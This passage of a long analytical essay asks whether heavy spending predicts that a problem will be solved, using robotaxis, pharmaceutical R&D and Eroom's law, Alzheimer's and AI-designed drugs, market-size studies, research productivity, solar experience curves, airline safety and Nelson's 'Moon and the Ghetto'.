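Karpathy suspected that companies had simply moved the driver to a remote centre, though he admitted that he didn't know the details of Waymo's system. The California figures count against the idea that remote staff do all the driving. With 4 stops per 100 rides, at least 96 rides in 100 had no such stop, and the state or Waymo's auditors would almost certainly have noticed if employees were steering the cars the rest of the time. He was more convincing when he said that the service was uneconomical and that self-driving would not be finished until people no longer needed a driving licence, which is still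 a long way off.

### Tractability at a price

More effort did lead to progress in autonomous driving. The problem is solved if solving it means having fewer injury crashes than the average driver on ordinary streets in the five metropolitan areas in Waymo's data. Nobody has yet shown the same result on freeways, in heavy snow or in most of the world's cities.

The tractability premise also requires that someone be willing to pay what a solution costs. So far investors have paid most of the cost and passengers only a small part. Alphabet could afford to wait seventeen years. Ford and General Motors were also rich, but they had other uses for the money and stopped. A problem can therefore be tractable for the industry and still ruin a company whose backers expect a return within five or ten years.

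Spending was a poor guide to which companies would succeed. In 2018 an observer might have argued that General Motors was bound to succeed because it was putting billions into Cruise and would profit hugely from a working robotaxi. The same argument applied to Uber and, a little later, to Argo AI. None of the three succeeded, although someone who predicted only that one of the big spenders would succeed was right.

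The delay did less damage than it would have in some other fields. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads, and a safer car that arrives three or ten years late can still save people who would have died afterwards, though not those who died during the delay.

It is also hard to say how much of the progress came from the industry's own spending. Modern driverless cars depend on neural networks, and university researchers and internet companies developed many of the important ideas behind them for other purposes. If the industry had spent the same $100 billion on the methods of 2009, it might have made much less progress.

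## Drug discovery: more money and fewer drugs per dollar

Drug companies have spent heavily on research for much longer than robotaxi companies have. Their incentive is also strong, because regulators won't let them sell a new drug until they show that it works. They have produced many good drugs. But between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about a hundredfold, even though many research tools became far faster and cheaper.

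### How a drug reaches approval

Researchers usually start with a target, most often a protein that they think plays a part in a disease. They screen many chemical compounds for ones that act on the target, improve the best of them, and test these in cells and animals. If a compound still looks promising, the company begins trials in people. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives the following figures from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator:

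| Phase | People | Main question | Length | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 20 to 100 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | About 70% |
| II | Up to several hundred | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| III | 300 to 3,000 | Does it work better than the alternative? | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |

Multiplying the three shares gives the chance that a drug entering Phase I gets through all three:

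0.70 × 0.33 × 0.275 ≈ 6.4 percent

Other counts show more failures in Phase I and fewer in Phase III, but a similar overall approval rate. BIO, an American trade association, estimated that drugs in trials between 2011 and 2020 had a 7.9 percent chance of approval.

The revenue from each approved drug therefore has to cover the cost of about fifteen that fail. If a company spends an average of $170 million on each drug that enters trials, and 6.4 percent succeed, it spends about $2.7 billion per success. It could halve that figure by halving the cost of trials or by doubling the share of drugs that succeed.

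### Eroom's law

In 2012 Jack Scannell and three colleagues named the decline Eroom's law in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*. The name is "Moore" spelled backwards, because the trend is the opposite of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2* quotes the paper's finding that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research, after inflation, had halved roughly every nine years since 1950. Over the sixty years to 2010, that is a roughly hundredfold fall.

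Over part of the same period, the number of drug-like compounds chemists could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold. DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster, and the cost of testing a collection of compounds against a protein fell tenfold. Scannell and Bosley (2016) argue in *When Quality Beats Quantity* that either something very powerful worked against these gains or many of them were illusory.

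The FDA kept approving about 20 to 30 new drugs a year until around 2010, according to Scannell's OECD essay *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*. The industry maintained this rate by roughly doubling its real spending every nine years. Rescher had described the same pattern in science as a whole, with steady output from exponentially growing resources.

Companies got more drugs by continuing to spend, so the tractability premise held in a weak sense, but they paid more and more for each one. Someone who knew in 1950 that research budgets would grow about a hundredfold by 2010 might have overestimated how many drugs a year companies would be producing by then.

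### The causes proposed in 2012

Scannell and his colleagues proposed four main causes, one of which was the "better than the Beatles" problem. It would be hard to sell new pop songs if every song had to be better than the Beatles, the old records were free and nobody ever tired of them. New drugs face similar competition because old ones still work after their patents expire, and the price of generic copies often settles at about a tenth of the original. Generics made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and now make up more than 90 percent. A company therefore has little to gain from a slightly better blood pressure pill, even if the pill was easy to discover.

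Regulators had also become more cautious. After thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, the United States began in 1962 to require proof that a drug works, in addition to evidence that it is safe. Later scandals led to more requirements, and regulators seldom removed old ones.

The paper called another cause the "throw money at it" tendency. Research had been very profitable, and the first company to launch a new type of drug could earn far more than the next, so companies hired more scientists and started more projects. They could afford to do this even when the extra people added little. Large budgets were partly a result of past profits, and would have misled an outsider who took them as a sign of good prospects. This cause is the easiest to reverse, since a company that cuts wasteful projects gets more drugs per dollar without any scientific advance.

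Finally, the paper argued that companies had put too much faith in molecular biology and brute-force screening. They expected that understanding a disease's molecules and screening enough compounds against them would lead to more drugs that worked in patients.

A more popular explanation is that researchers have already found the drugs that were easy to find. Scannell and Bosley object that this is often circular, because people judge how hard the remaining drugs are to find by how much it costs to find them. The explanation may also understate how hard the old discoveries were. They suggest defining the easy targets more specifically, as diseases for which researchers have a good way to test drugs before giving them to patients.

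### Predictive validity

A company can't try every compound in patients, so it first uses a substitute, such as a dish of cells, a sick mouse or a computer model. The substitute's predictive validity is how well its ranking of compounds matches how they would rank in patients. Scannell and Bosley measure this as a correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

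Suppose that compounds' laboratory scores and their true effects in patients both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of ρ between them. Only the best 1 in 1,000 compounds would work as a drug, which means those at least 3.09 standard deviations above the average. If a company chooses a compound that scores y standard deviations above the average in the laboratory, its chance of having a working drug is:

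P(works) = 1 − Φ((3.09 − ρy) / √(1 − ρ²))

Here Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. A company that screens more compounds can be choosier. A compound that just makes the top 1 in 1,000 has a score of 3.09, one that just makes the top 1 in 10,000 has 3.72, and one that just makes the top 1 in 100,000 has 4.26. The chances of success are then:

| Compound chosen | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.6 |
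|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 1.2% | 2.2% | 3.7% | 6.1% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 7.8% | 14.2% |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | 2.9% | 6.5% | 13.4% | 25.3% |

Suppose a company uses a test with a correlation of 0.5 to choose the top 1 in 1,000 compounds, and its drugs have a 3.7 percent chance of working. It then buys robots that can screen a hundred times as many compounds but can only run a simpler test, with a correlation of 0.3. The chance falls to 2.9 percent. With the old test, the robots would have raised it to 13.4 percent.

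Scannell and Bosley found that over much of the range they studied, a change of 0.1 in the correlation matters more than a tenfold change in the number of compounds, and can sometimes offset a hundredfold change. Yet they think most people in drug discovery would regard a difference of 0.1 as small or impossible to detect, while a tenfold gain in speed is obvious to everyone, including the managers who set budgets.

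Several mediocre tests don't make up for not having a good one, because each wrongly rejects some good compounds. In one of Scannell and Bosley's examples, a tenth of all compounds are good and each test passes its top tenth. A company using a single test with a correlation of 0.9 has to screen 14 compounds for each good one it finds. With two tests in a row at 0.7 it has to screen 33, and with three at 0.6 it has to screen 70.

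They think this explains much of Eroom's law. Animal models of bacterial infection and high blood pressure had high predictive validity, so they led to good drugs. Once those drugs became cheap generics, companies lost interest in the diseases, and the best models fell out of commercial use. Researchers moved on to diseases with poor models and kept using them because they had nothing better. In the 1950s and 1960s, doctors had also tried new drugs on patients much more freely. This testing was slow and would be unacceptable today, but results in some patients predict results in others very well.

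Nobody has measured whether average predictive validity fell, which is the weak point of this theory. Scannell and Bosley show that a small fall would have cancelled enormous gains in speed. Measuring a model's validity precisely would require testing many compounds both in the model and in people, including compounds that failed in the model, so they accept that estimates will be educated guesses at best.

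Indirect evidence suggests that many drug projects rest on unreliable laboratory results. A result that other scientists can't repeat is unlikely to predict anything about patients. *Managing risks in drug discovery* describes two attempts by industry scientists to check published findings. In one, they found discrepancies with the published data in most of the drug projects they examined. In the other, they could reproduce the main findings of only 6 of 53 landmark cancer studies. According to the review, "reproducibility" has no agreed definition, so the exact rates are uncertain.

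Animal research on stroke has an especially bad record. Companies have tested many drugs that protected animals' brain cells after a stroke, and nearly all have failed in patients. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* reports no evidence that results from animal stroke research carry over to patients, "despite massive investment". This is too sweeping, because drugs that dissolve clots work in both animals and people.

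According to the OECD essay, companies have little incentive to spend more on better models, even though such models are valuable. A company can patent a new molecule, but once a model has led to a treatment that works in early trials, competitors can copy the approach without having paid for the model. Research on surrogate endpoints for cancer trials has the same problem. In 2018, about 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials based on models that, according to the essay, nearly everyone involved believed to be inadequate.

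So the allocation premise can be false even when companies spend billions on the right disease. In cancer, companies spent much of the money on more compounds, when a better way of choosing among them might have done more good.

### Whether the decline has ended

The steep fall in drugs per dollar stopped around 2010. Since then, approvals have roughly doubled and drugs per dollar have risen a little. Someone who extended Eroom's law from 2010 would have predicted that a dollar of research in 2025 would produce less than a third as many drugs as in 2010, which was much too pessimistic.

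Predictive validity may explain the improvement too. Researchers can use genetic tests to match a drug to the patients whose disease it suits, and can build good models of diseases that a single faulty gene causes. Many of these diseases are rare, so the average new drug now has fewer potential patients. Counting approvals therefore makes the recovery look larger than it is.

*The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024) examined the 200 largest pharmaceutical firms and more than 80,000 clinical trials between 2012 and 2023. It estimated that a new drug cost more than $3.5 billion and found that efficiency had recently stabilised. But too many drugs were still failing late in development, when failure is most expensive, and the paper concluded that a lasting turnaround "remains elusive".

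The consulting firm Deloitte measures something different, the return that large companies can expect on their research. It estimates what their late-stage drugs will earn, adjusts for the chance of failure, and works out what yearly rate of interest this represents on the money spent. Some of the results from Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move* are:

| Year | Projected return |
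|---|---|
| 2010 | 10.1% |
| 2014 | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 1.5% |
| 2021 | 6.8% |
| 2022 | 1.2% |
| 2023 | 4.3% |
| 2025 | 7.0% |

COVID-19 products caused the peak in 2021. The return dropped the next year partly because regulators had approved the most valuable ones, so they no longer counted as drugs in development.

The latest rise depends on a small group of drugs for obesity and diabetes that imitate gut hormones such as GLP-1. Without them, the 2025 return would be 2.9 percent, down from 3.8 percent a year earlier, according to Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP-1 boom*. That is less than American government bonds paid. The median company expected 4.0 percent, and at least three quarters of the 20 companies were below the average.

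A high return also doesn't mean that drugs have become easier to discover. The GLP-1 drugs are profitable because so many people want them. In the year that the average return rose to 7.0 percent, the cost of developing a drug, including failures, rose from $2.23 billion to $2.67 billion. In 2010 it was $1.19 billion. After adjusting for the nearly 50 percent rise in American consumer prices over that period, the cost went up by about half.

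Other figures for 2025 are flat. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports 79 new drugs worldwide and steady industry-wide success rates, but development times as long as any in the past decade. Figures from the data company Citeline, published in Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years*, show that the number of drugs in development nearly quadrupled after 2001, then levelled off at just under 23,000 from 2024.

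These figures suggest that efficiency has leveled off after halving every nine years, but has regained very little of what it lost.

### Alzheimer's disease

Alzheimer's disease, the most common cause of dementia, meets almost every condition for inferring from spending that a problem will be solved. Tens of millions of people have it, and rich countries would pay a great deal for a cure. Cummings, Goldman and colleagues (2022), in *The costs of developing treatments for Alzheimer's disease*, estimated that private companies had spent $42.5 billion on clinical-stage Alzheimer's research since 1995, more than half of it on Phase III trials.

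*Alzheimer's disease drug-development pipeline* (Cummings, Morstorf and Zhong, 2014) counted 244 compounds in trials between 2002 and 2012. Regulators approved one, memantine, which can ease symptoms but doesn't slow the disease. That is a success rate of 0.4 percent, about a fifteenth of the usual rate.

Poor animal models were part of the reason. Mice don't naturally get Alzheimer's, so researchers give them human genes that make their brains fill with plaques of amyloid, a protein that also builds up in patients. Many treatments removed the plaques or improved the memory of these mice and then failed in people. Results in people could also mislead. Several companies developed pills that lowered the amount of amyloid patients made, but the patients did no better, and in some trials their thinking got slightly worse.

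After each failure, researchers couldn't tell whether amyloid was the wrong target or the drug was too weak or given too late. Many companies targeted amyloid again, using stronger drugs and treating patients earlier, much as the solver in Wu's model returns to old approaches after learning that a problem is hard.

This persistence eventually had some success. The FDA fully approved lecanemab in 2023 and donanemab in 2024, both antibodies that clear amyloid from the brain and slow the disease. In *Lecanemab in Early Alzheimer's Disease* (2023), van Dyck, Swanson and colleagues gave 1,795 people the antibody or a placebo for 18 months. On an 18-point scale of memory and everyday function, the placebo group got worse by 1.66 points and the lecanemab group by 1.21, 27 percent less.

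If the placebo group declined at a steady rate, it took about 13 months to lose 1.21 points, so lecanemab delayed the decline by about five months over a year and a half. Donanemab's effect was similar. *Donanemab in Early Symptomatic Alzheimer Disease* (Sims, Zimmer and colleagues, 2023) reported a difference of 0.7 points, or 29 percent, on the same scale after 76 weeks.

Doctors disagree about whether patients would notice this. Researchers have estimated that a change of 1 to 2 points on the scale is meaningful for one person, and both averages fall below that. Defenders of the drugs reply that this threshold applies to changes in individual patients, not differences between groups. They add that the benefit may keep growing with longer treatment, but the trials were too short to settle that.

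The drugs also have serious risks. Scans showed brain swelling in 12.6 percent of people on lecanemab and 24.0 percent on donanemab, compared with about 2 percent on placebo. The swelling usually caused no symptoms, but the investigators linked three deaths to donanemab.

Detecting a real benefit had already proved hard with a third antibody, aducanumab, whose two large trials gave conflicting results on whether it helped patients. The FDA still gave it accelerated approval in 2021 because it cleared amyloid. Few doctors used it, and its maker, Biogen, discontinued it in 2024.

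More recently, Novo Nordisk tested semaglutide, a GLP-1 drug, in about 3,800 people with early Alzheimer's. The idea was reasonable because diabetes patients who took GLP-1 drugs had been less likely to develop dementia. In November 2025 the company announced that semaglutide had not slowed the disease.

More than $40 billion in spending has helped to modestly delay the disease's progress in people in the early stages. Nobody can yet stop the disease or restore what patients have lost. Someone who predicted in 1995 that heavy spending would lead to progress was right, but the progress took nearly thirty years, and many patients died in the meantime.

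### Drugs designed with AI

AI can help choose a target, design a molecule or predict how the molecule will behave in the body. Supporters hope that this will make more drugs succeed. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues, 2024) found that 21 of 24 such drugs had passed Phase I, well above the industry's usual rate. In Phase II, 4 out of 10 had passed, which is about normal.

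Ten drugs are too few to show much. If 4 out of 10 succeed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 74 percent. But newer data, also from a fairly small sample, show the same pattern. Roland compared drugs from small companies that used AI with drugs from similar companies that did not. Over the latest three years, 75 percent of the AI group's drugs passed Phase I, a substantially higher share than in the other group. In Phase II the two groups did about equally well, and too few drugs had finished Phase III to compare.

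AI would plausibly help with Phase I first, because that phase mainly tests whether a molecule is safe and reaches the right dose, and chemists have a lot of data on which molecules do. When a drug fails in Phase II, it is usually because blocking or activating its target doesn't help patients, and even a perfectly designed molecule can't overcome that.

Better Phase I results alone would help only to a limited extent. Based on the FDA's figures, raising Phase I success from 70 to 85 percent would increase the chance of passing all three phases from 6.4 to 7.7 percent. Doubling Phase II success would increase it to 12.7 percent. The AI drugs did no worse in Phase II, which is a good sign, because if AI had only helped weak drugs get past Phase I, more of them should have failed at the next stage.

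By mid-November 2026 the FDA had not approved any drug that AI had discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that Nimbus discovered and Takeda is developing. About 70 percent of patients in its two main trials had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 percent on placebo. In a direct comparison with Sotyktu, an approved drug with the same target, 35 percent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, versus 14 percent on Sotyktu, as pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reported. The FDA plans to decide whether to approve zasocitinib in mid-March 2027.

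Zasocitinib is a good drug, but people disagree about how much credit AI deserves for it. Nimbus used machine learning and physics-based simulations to assess more than 13,000 compounds, but its own head of research has said he wouldn't call it the first approved AI drug. Researchers already knew the target, so the drug is better evidence that computers can help design a molecule than that they can find a target.

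Rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's pill for a disease that scars the lungs, is a better test of this because AI found both the molecule and its target. In a trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres on average over 12 weeks on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on placebo. Each of the trial's four groups had fewer than 20 people, so the true effect could be much smaller. A Phase III trial with about 320 patients began in China in September 2026, and its main results should come in 2029.

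Other AI drugs have failed. Verge Genomics' treatment for the nerve disease ALS didn't get past Phase I, and Recursion had two setbacks, according to PharmaVoice. Recursion is still testing a drug for a condition that covers the bowel with precancerous polyps. The drug reduced the area of polyps by a median of 43 percent in three months.

These trials can't show what current AI can do, because drug development takes so long. Nimbus identified zasocitinib in 2020, and AI has improved greatly since then. The OECD essay predicted that AI would have only a modest effect in the near term, because the data on poorly understood diseases are too unreliable to train it on. That was a fair point about programs that look for patterns in existing data, but newer systems can also plan experiments and check published work for errors, so they might help produce better data and better models of disease.

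Even so, a company that started with a perfect molecule today would need several years of trials, so 2026's AI will mostly affect the number of approved drugs in the 2030s. Deloitte has seen earlier hopes take longer than expected to be met, and notes that each of its sixteen yearly reports named some technology that might fix the industry's productivity.

### Higher standards and harder diseases

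Defenders of the industry can reply that drugs cost more because approval now requires much better evidence than it did in 1955. Some of the extra money therefore bought knowledge about which drugs work and which are dangerous, a benefit that Eroom's law doesn't measure. The remaining diseases are also harder to treat, partly because researchers have already found treatments for many of the easier ones.

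The number of drugs is a poor measure of medical progress, because a COVID-19 vaccine that protected billions of people counts the same as a cancer drug that adds a few weeks of life. Some recent drugs have been major advances. In the 1980s most people with AIDS died within a couple of years, but someone who starts HIV treatment early today can expect to live almost as long as anyone else. A few months of pills now cure more than 95 percent of people with hepatitis C. Patients also still benefit from earlier research through cheap generics, even though those generics make new research less profitable.

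This reply is right about the total benefit, and it explains part of the rise in costs, but not why so many drugs still fail after looking good in the laboratory. Higher approval standards wouldn't matter much if companies could predict which drugs would meet them. The reply also supports the argument from spending less than it might seem to, because if the remaining diseases are harder, past successes are a poor guide to what the next $10 billion will achieve. The industry's record is a good reason to expect further valuable drugs, but a much weaker reason to expect one for a particular disease by a particular date.

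## What separates problems that yield to money from those that do not

Robotaxis and Alzheimer's drugs are well known partly because they took so long and cost so much, so a defender of the argument from spending can fairly object that critics hand-pick such cases. Journalists write about the $100 billion that went into driverless cars, but seldom about a company that spent heavily and successfully on developing longer-lasting paint. A list of successes that starts with the Moon landing is hand-picked too. Better evidence comes from studies that take a whole class of problems, including little-known ones, and compare those that attracted more money with those that attracted less.

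### Larger markets and new drugs

Economists have asked whether diseases with larger markets get more new drugs. This is hard to test because a good drug also creates its own market, so sales and new drugs can rise together even if the prospect of sales has no influence on research.

Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, avoided this problem by using the ageing of the American baby boom, which made some markets grow and others shrink for reasons unrelated to science. They worked out the ages of each drug type's users, calculated how population and income changes would affect each market, and counted the drugs the FDA approved.

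When the potential market for a type of drug was 1 percent larger, about 4 percent more new non-generic drugs appeared. For drugs with an active ingredient never before sold in the United States, the figure was 4 to 6 percent. "Potential market" here covers only the number of people and their incomes. Other data suggested that when it rose by 1 percent, actual sales rose by about 4 percent, so the number of new drugs grew roughly in proportion to sales.

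Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2015), in *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation*, found a much weaker effect with sales data from around the world. Their estimate of the elasticity, the percentage change in new drugs for each 1 percent change in the expected market, was 0.23. If e is the elasticity, the number of new drugs is proportional to the size of the market raised to the power e. The two results then have very different implications:

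| Growth of the market | Extra new drugs if e = 1 | Extra new drugs if e = 0.23 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% larger | 10% | 2% |
| Twice as large | 100% | 17% |
| Ten times as large | 900% | 70% |

With the lower elasticity, a market would have to be about 20 times as large to get twice as many drugs. On average, each additional drug required $2.5 billion of additional revenue.

Dubois and colleagues suggest two reasons why the elasticity is below 1. More drugs in a market mean more competition and lower profits on each, and companies may use up the best ideas first. Most earlier studies found a figure of about 0.5, so Acemoglu and Linn's result is at the high end.

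Studies that count clinical trials instead of finished drugs tend to find a larger response to market size. After the United States began to subsidise medicines for elderly people through Medicare Part D in 2006, each 1 percent of market growth led to roughly 2.8 percent more early-stage trials. Dubois and colleagues think it possible that a larger market prompts many more trials but a smaller share of them succeed. If so, anyone who judged the chance of success by the number of trials would be too optimistic.

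The same programme seems to have had no effect on the underlying science. Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins, in *Market Size and Research: Evidence from the Pharmaceutical Industry*, found no causal relationship between market size and biomedical research in the decade after it began. A larger market may therefore lead companies to develop more drugs based on existing science, but help little when nobody understands the disease.

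Together, the studies support the claim that spending on a problem is some evidence that it will be solved. They don't support a stronger claim because they count new drugs rather than cures, and because an average across diseases can show progress even when there has been none on some of them.

### Research effort per unit of progress

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb made the best-known comparison across industries in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They defined research productivity as:

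research productivity = growth rate / effective number of researchers

Bloom and his colleagues measured research productivity as a growth rate divided by the number of researchers, which they estimated by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker. The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years, but keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Research productivity also fell for crop yields and medical research. Across the American economy, it halved about every 13 years, so the country would have to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same rate. The decline is particularly steep in drug discovery, where it is known as Eroom's law.

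Yet computer chips are one of the most successful technologies in history. The effort spent on improving them rose 18-fold over some 43 years, doubling about every ten years, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled five times per decade. Each doubling of effort therefore went with a 32-fold improvement. Growing budgets also sustained a steady rate of progress in drug discovery for decades, but each new drug only added to the existing ones, whereas each improvement in chips multiplied the gains from all the earlier ones.

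Critics have attacked both parts of the formula. Thomas Philippon argued in *Additive Growth* (2022) that productivity tends to rise by a constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage. Suppose the same team of plant breeders adds 0.05 tonnes per hectare to wheat yields every year. By the time yields have risen from 2 to 4 tonnes, the growth rate has fallen from 2.5 to 1.25 percent. Research productivity by Bloom's definition has halved, although the breeders add as much each year as before. This weakens the result but doesn't overturn it, because American research effort has grown more than twentyfold since the 1930s, so progress per researcher has fallen even if one measures it in absolute amounts.

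Teresa Fort and colleagues raised a different objection in *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025). Using 46 years of data on American companies, they found that patents per researcher had risen and that the link between patents and company growth was fairly stable, while growth unrelated to patents had declined. They also found little sign of a general decline in high-quality patents, which matters because companies can raise their patent counts by splitting one idea into several patents. If the paper is right, some of the apparent decline in research productivity comes from causes outside the laboratory.

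The dispute matters less for a single problem than for the whole economy. Someone judging one problem needs to know how much progress each doubling of effort has brought there, which ranges from the 32-fold gain in chips to almost nothing.

### Costs that fall with experience

In manufacturing, progress is often regular enough to forecast. The engineer Theodore Wright reported in 1936 that each time the total number of aircraft built doubled, the labour needed for each one fell by about 20 percent. Economists call such a pattern an experience curve:

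cost of a unit = cost of the first unit × Q^(−b)

Here Q is the total number of units made so far, and b sets how steep the curve is. Each doubling of Q cuts the cost by 1 − 2^(−b), which is 20 percent if b is 0.32. At that rate, ten doublings, or about a thousand times as many units, reduce the cost to 11 percent of its original level.

Béla Nagy and three colleagues tested this formula on 62 technologies, from chemicals to electronics, in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). They picked various past dates and forecast later costs using only the data from before each date. Wright's formula did best, but one in which costs fall by a fixed percentage every year did almost as well. Because the output of most of these technologies grew exponentially, the two formulas gave similar forecasts, and the data can't show whether producing more made the products cheaper.

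Selection is a problem here too. Drawing a technology's cost curve takes years of production data, so products that companies abandoned early are missing. Some products even get more expensive. Arnulf Grubler found in 2010 that French nuclear reactors cost more to build as the country gained experience.

Solar cells are the standard example of a steep curve. Bell Laboratories demonstrated a practical silicon cell in 1954, but it was far too expensive for ordinary electricity. Satellite builders bought cells anyway, because a satellite had few other sources of power. In the 1970s, operators of navigation buoys and remote radio relays bought them to avoid replacing batteries. Japan began subsidising rooftop panels in the 1990s, and Germany guaranteed a high price for solar electricity from 2000. Chinese manufacturers then built much larger factories to meet the demand.

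Max Roser reports in *Why did renewables become so cheap so fast?* (2020) that the inflation-adjusted price of solar panels fell from $106 per watt in 1976 to 38 cents in 2019, dropping about 20 percent with each doubling of installed capacity. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik concluded in 2018 that public and private research contributed most to the decline between 1980 and 2012, and that larger factories became nearly as important after 2001. Government support for the market helped bring about both by giving companies a reason to invest.

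At every stage, people bought the existing cells because they wanted them or because a government subsidized the purchase, and the revenue paid for the next improvement. A robotaxi company had no such customers, since a car that drives itself most of the time still needs a paid driver.

Even well-informed people underestimated solar power. MIT Technology Review's *Why We Can't Solve Big Problems* (2012) said that no renewable source could compete with fossil fuels on price, and expected none to do so soon without an American energy policy or international treaties. Eight years later, the International Energy Agency described the best solar projects as some of the cheapest sources of electricity in history. The magazine was right that governments would have to help, but subsidies in a few countries were enough.

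### How flying became safe

Airline safety is a better comparison for faults that hurt people, because the aim was reliability rather than a lower price. In *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated passengers' risk of dying on commercial flights worldwide. The risk fell from 1 in 350,000 per boarding between 1968 and 1977 to 1 in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, about a fortieth of its earlier level.

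Airlines and manufacturers paid for much of this improvement, including more reliable engines, better instruments and simulator training. They had good reason to, since a crash destroys an expensive aircraft and frightens customers. But passengers can't tell which of two airlines is safer, and a company that learns from a near miss doesn't necessarily tell its rivals. Accident investigation and regulation addressed both problems.

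Investigators found causes of crashes that the manufacturers had missed. The Comet was the first jet airliner in commercial service, and two of them broke up over the Mediterranean in early 1954. British government engineers put a whole fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside to simulate flights, until the metal split. The tests showed that repeated pressurisation had weakened the metal around openings in the cabin. The findings were public, so both Boeing and the Comet's maker could use them.

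In 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines' pilots. In response, the government set up a confidential scheme in 1976 for pilots to report their mistakes. NASA runs it because pilots might be reluctant to report mistakes to the regulator that can take away their licences.

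The regulator also required large airliners to carry an alarm that warns the crew when the plane is too close to the ground. Without the rule, an airline that bought the alarm would have had higher costs than one that didn't, and few passengers would have known which airlines had it.

The system still fails sometimes. Boeing's 737 MAX had a flight-control program that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. The regulator had let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work, and it allowed the MAX to keep flying after the first crash. Boeing had plenty of money and a strong incentive to make the aircraft safe, as its enormous losses after the crashes showed.

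Aviation had advantages that other fields lack. Nobody disputes whether an aircraft has crashed, flight recorders preserve evidence of the cause, and a repair that works on one aircraft works on every other of the same type. But engineers learned from accidents that killed thousands of people, so this method would be a poor way to prevent a disaster that must not happen even once.

### The Moon and the ghetto

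In 1977 the economist Richard Nelson asked, in *The Moon and the Ghetto*, why a country that could land people on the Moon could not solve the problems of its poor city districts. Heavy spending made the Moon landing possible. According to MIT Technology Review, the Apollo programme cost $24 billion (about $180 billion in 2012 money) and employed around 400,000 people. At its peak NASA received more than 4 percent of the federal budget.

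Money alone doesn't explain the difference, because governments have also spent a great deal on schools and welfare. Engineers knew the physics of a flight to the Moon, everyone could see whether it had succeeded, and it didn't require the public to change their behaviour. People disagreed about what caused poverty in the ghetto and what would count as a solution, and any reform depended on the cooperation of teachers, landlords, employers and residents. *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited* (Nelson, 2011) contrasts great advances against disease with little progress in how people educate children.

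Some problems also look technical when they are not. MIT Technology Review gives the example of famine, which people long thought was a food shortage that better farming could fix. The economist Amartya Sen showed that food production in Bengal was higher in the famine year of 1943. Hoarding, price rises and government purchases for the army had made food too expensive for the poor. More research on crop yields wouldn't have saved the three million people who died.

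In a 2008 *Nature* article, Nelson and Daniel Sarewitz, a professor of science and society, drew three rules from such comparisons. *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, from ASU News, explains the rules using the pair's contrast between vaccinating children and teaching them to read.

- The technology should contain most of the cause and effect that links the problem to its solution. A measles vaccine works in nearly every child, even if the nurse knows no immunology and the health system is badly run. A reading method works only through a teacher, and its results vary with the teacher, the child and the home.
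- People should be able to judge the effects by fairly uncontroversial standards. Cases of measles fall or they don't. Educators argue about which tests measure reading properly and which method deserves the credit.
- Research should improve a standardised technical core that already exists. Vaccines have had one for more than two centuries. Teaching has no method that has dominated widely or for long.

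Sarewitz and Nelson thought that when a problem doesn't meet their rules, governments should present research on it as a long-term search for basic knowledge that has a significant chance of failing.

The rules explain a lot, but there are exceptions on both sides. Mississippi rose from 49th among American states in fourth-grade reading in 2013 to ninth in 2024, after it trained teachers in phonics, sent coaches into schools and held back third graders who couldn't read well enough. Holding children back changes who takes the fourth-grade test, so part of the rise may be artificial. Still, a well-organised reform can apparently improve reading without a technology like a vaccine.

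HIV is an exception in the other direction. In 1984 the American health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped a vaccine would be ready for testing in about two years. Despite the long record of vaccines against other diseases, more than forty years of research have not produced one for HIV that works well enough to use. People who survive measles become immune, so researchers knew a vaccine could copy a natural process, but almost nobody clears an HIV infection unaided. An existing core for one disease may therefore be little help against another.

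The forecast in *Three rules for technological fixes* also fared badly. According to a blog post with the same title, the article applied its rules to climate change and recommended putting research effort into machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air ahead of low-carbon energy. Solar power has since become cheap and widespread, while air capture remains expensive and tiny in scale. In hindsight, solar cells fit all three rules, which are evidently easier to apply once the outcome is known. Solar cells turn sunlight into electricity with no help from the user, anyone can measure the price per watt, and the silicon cell was already over fifty years old.

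### Mathematics in 2026

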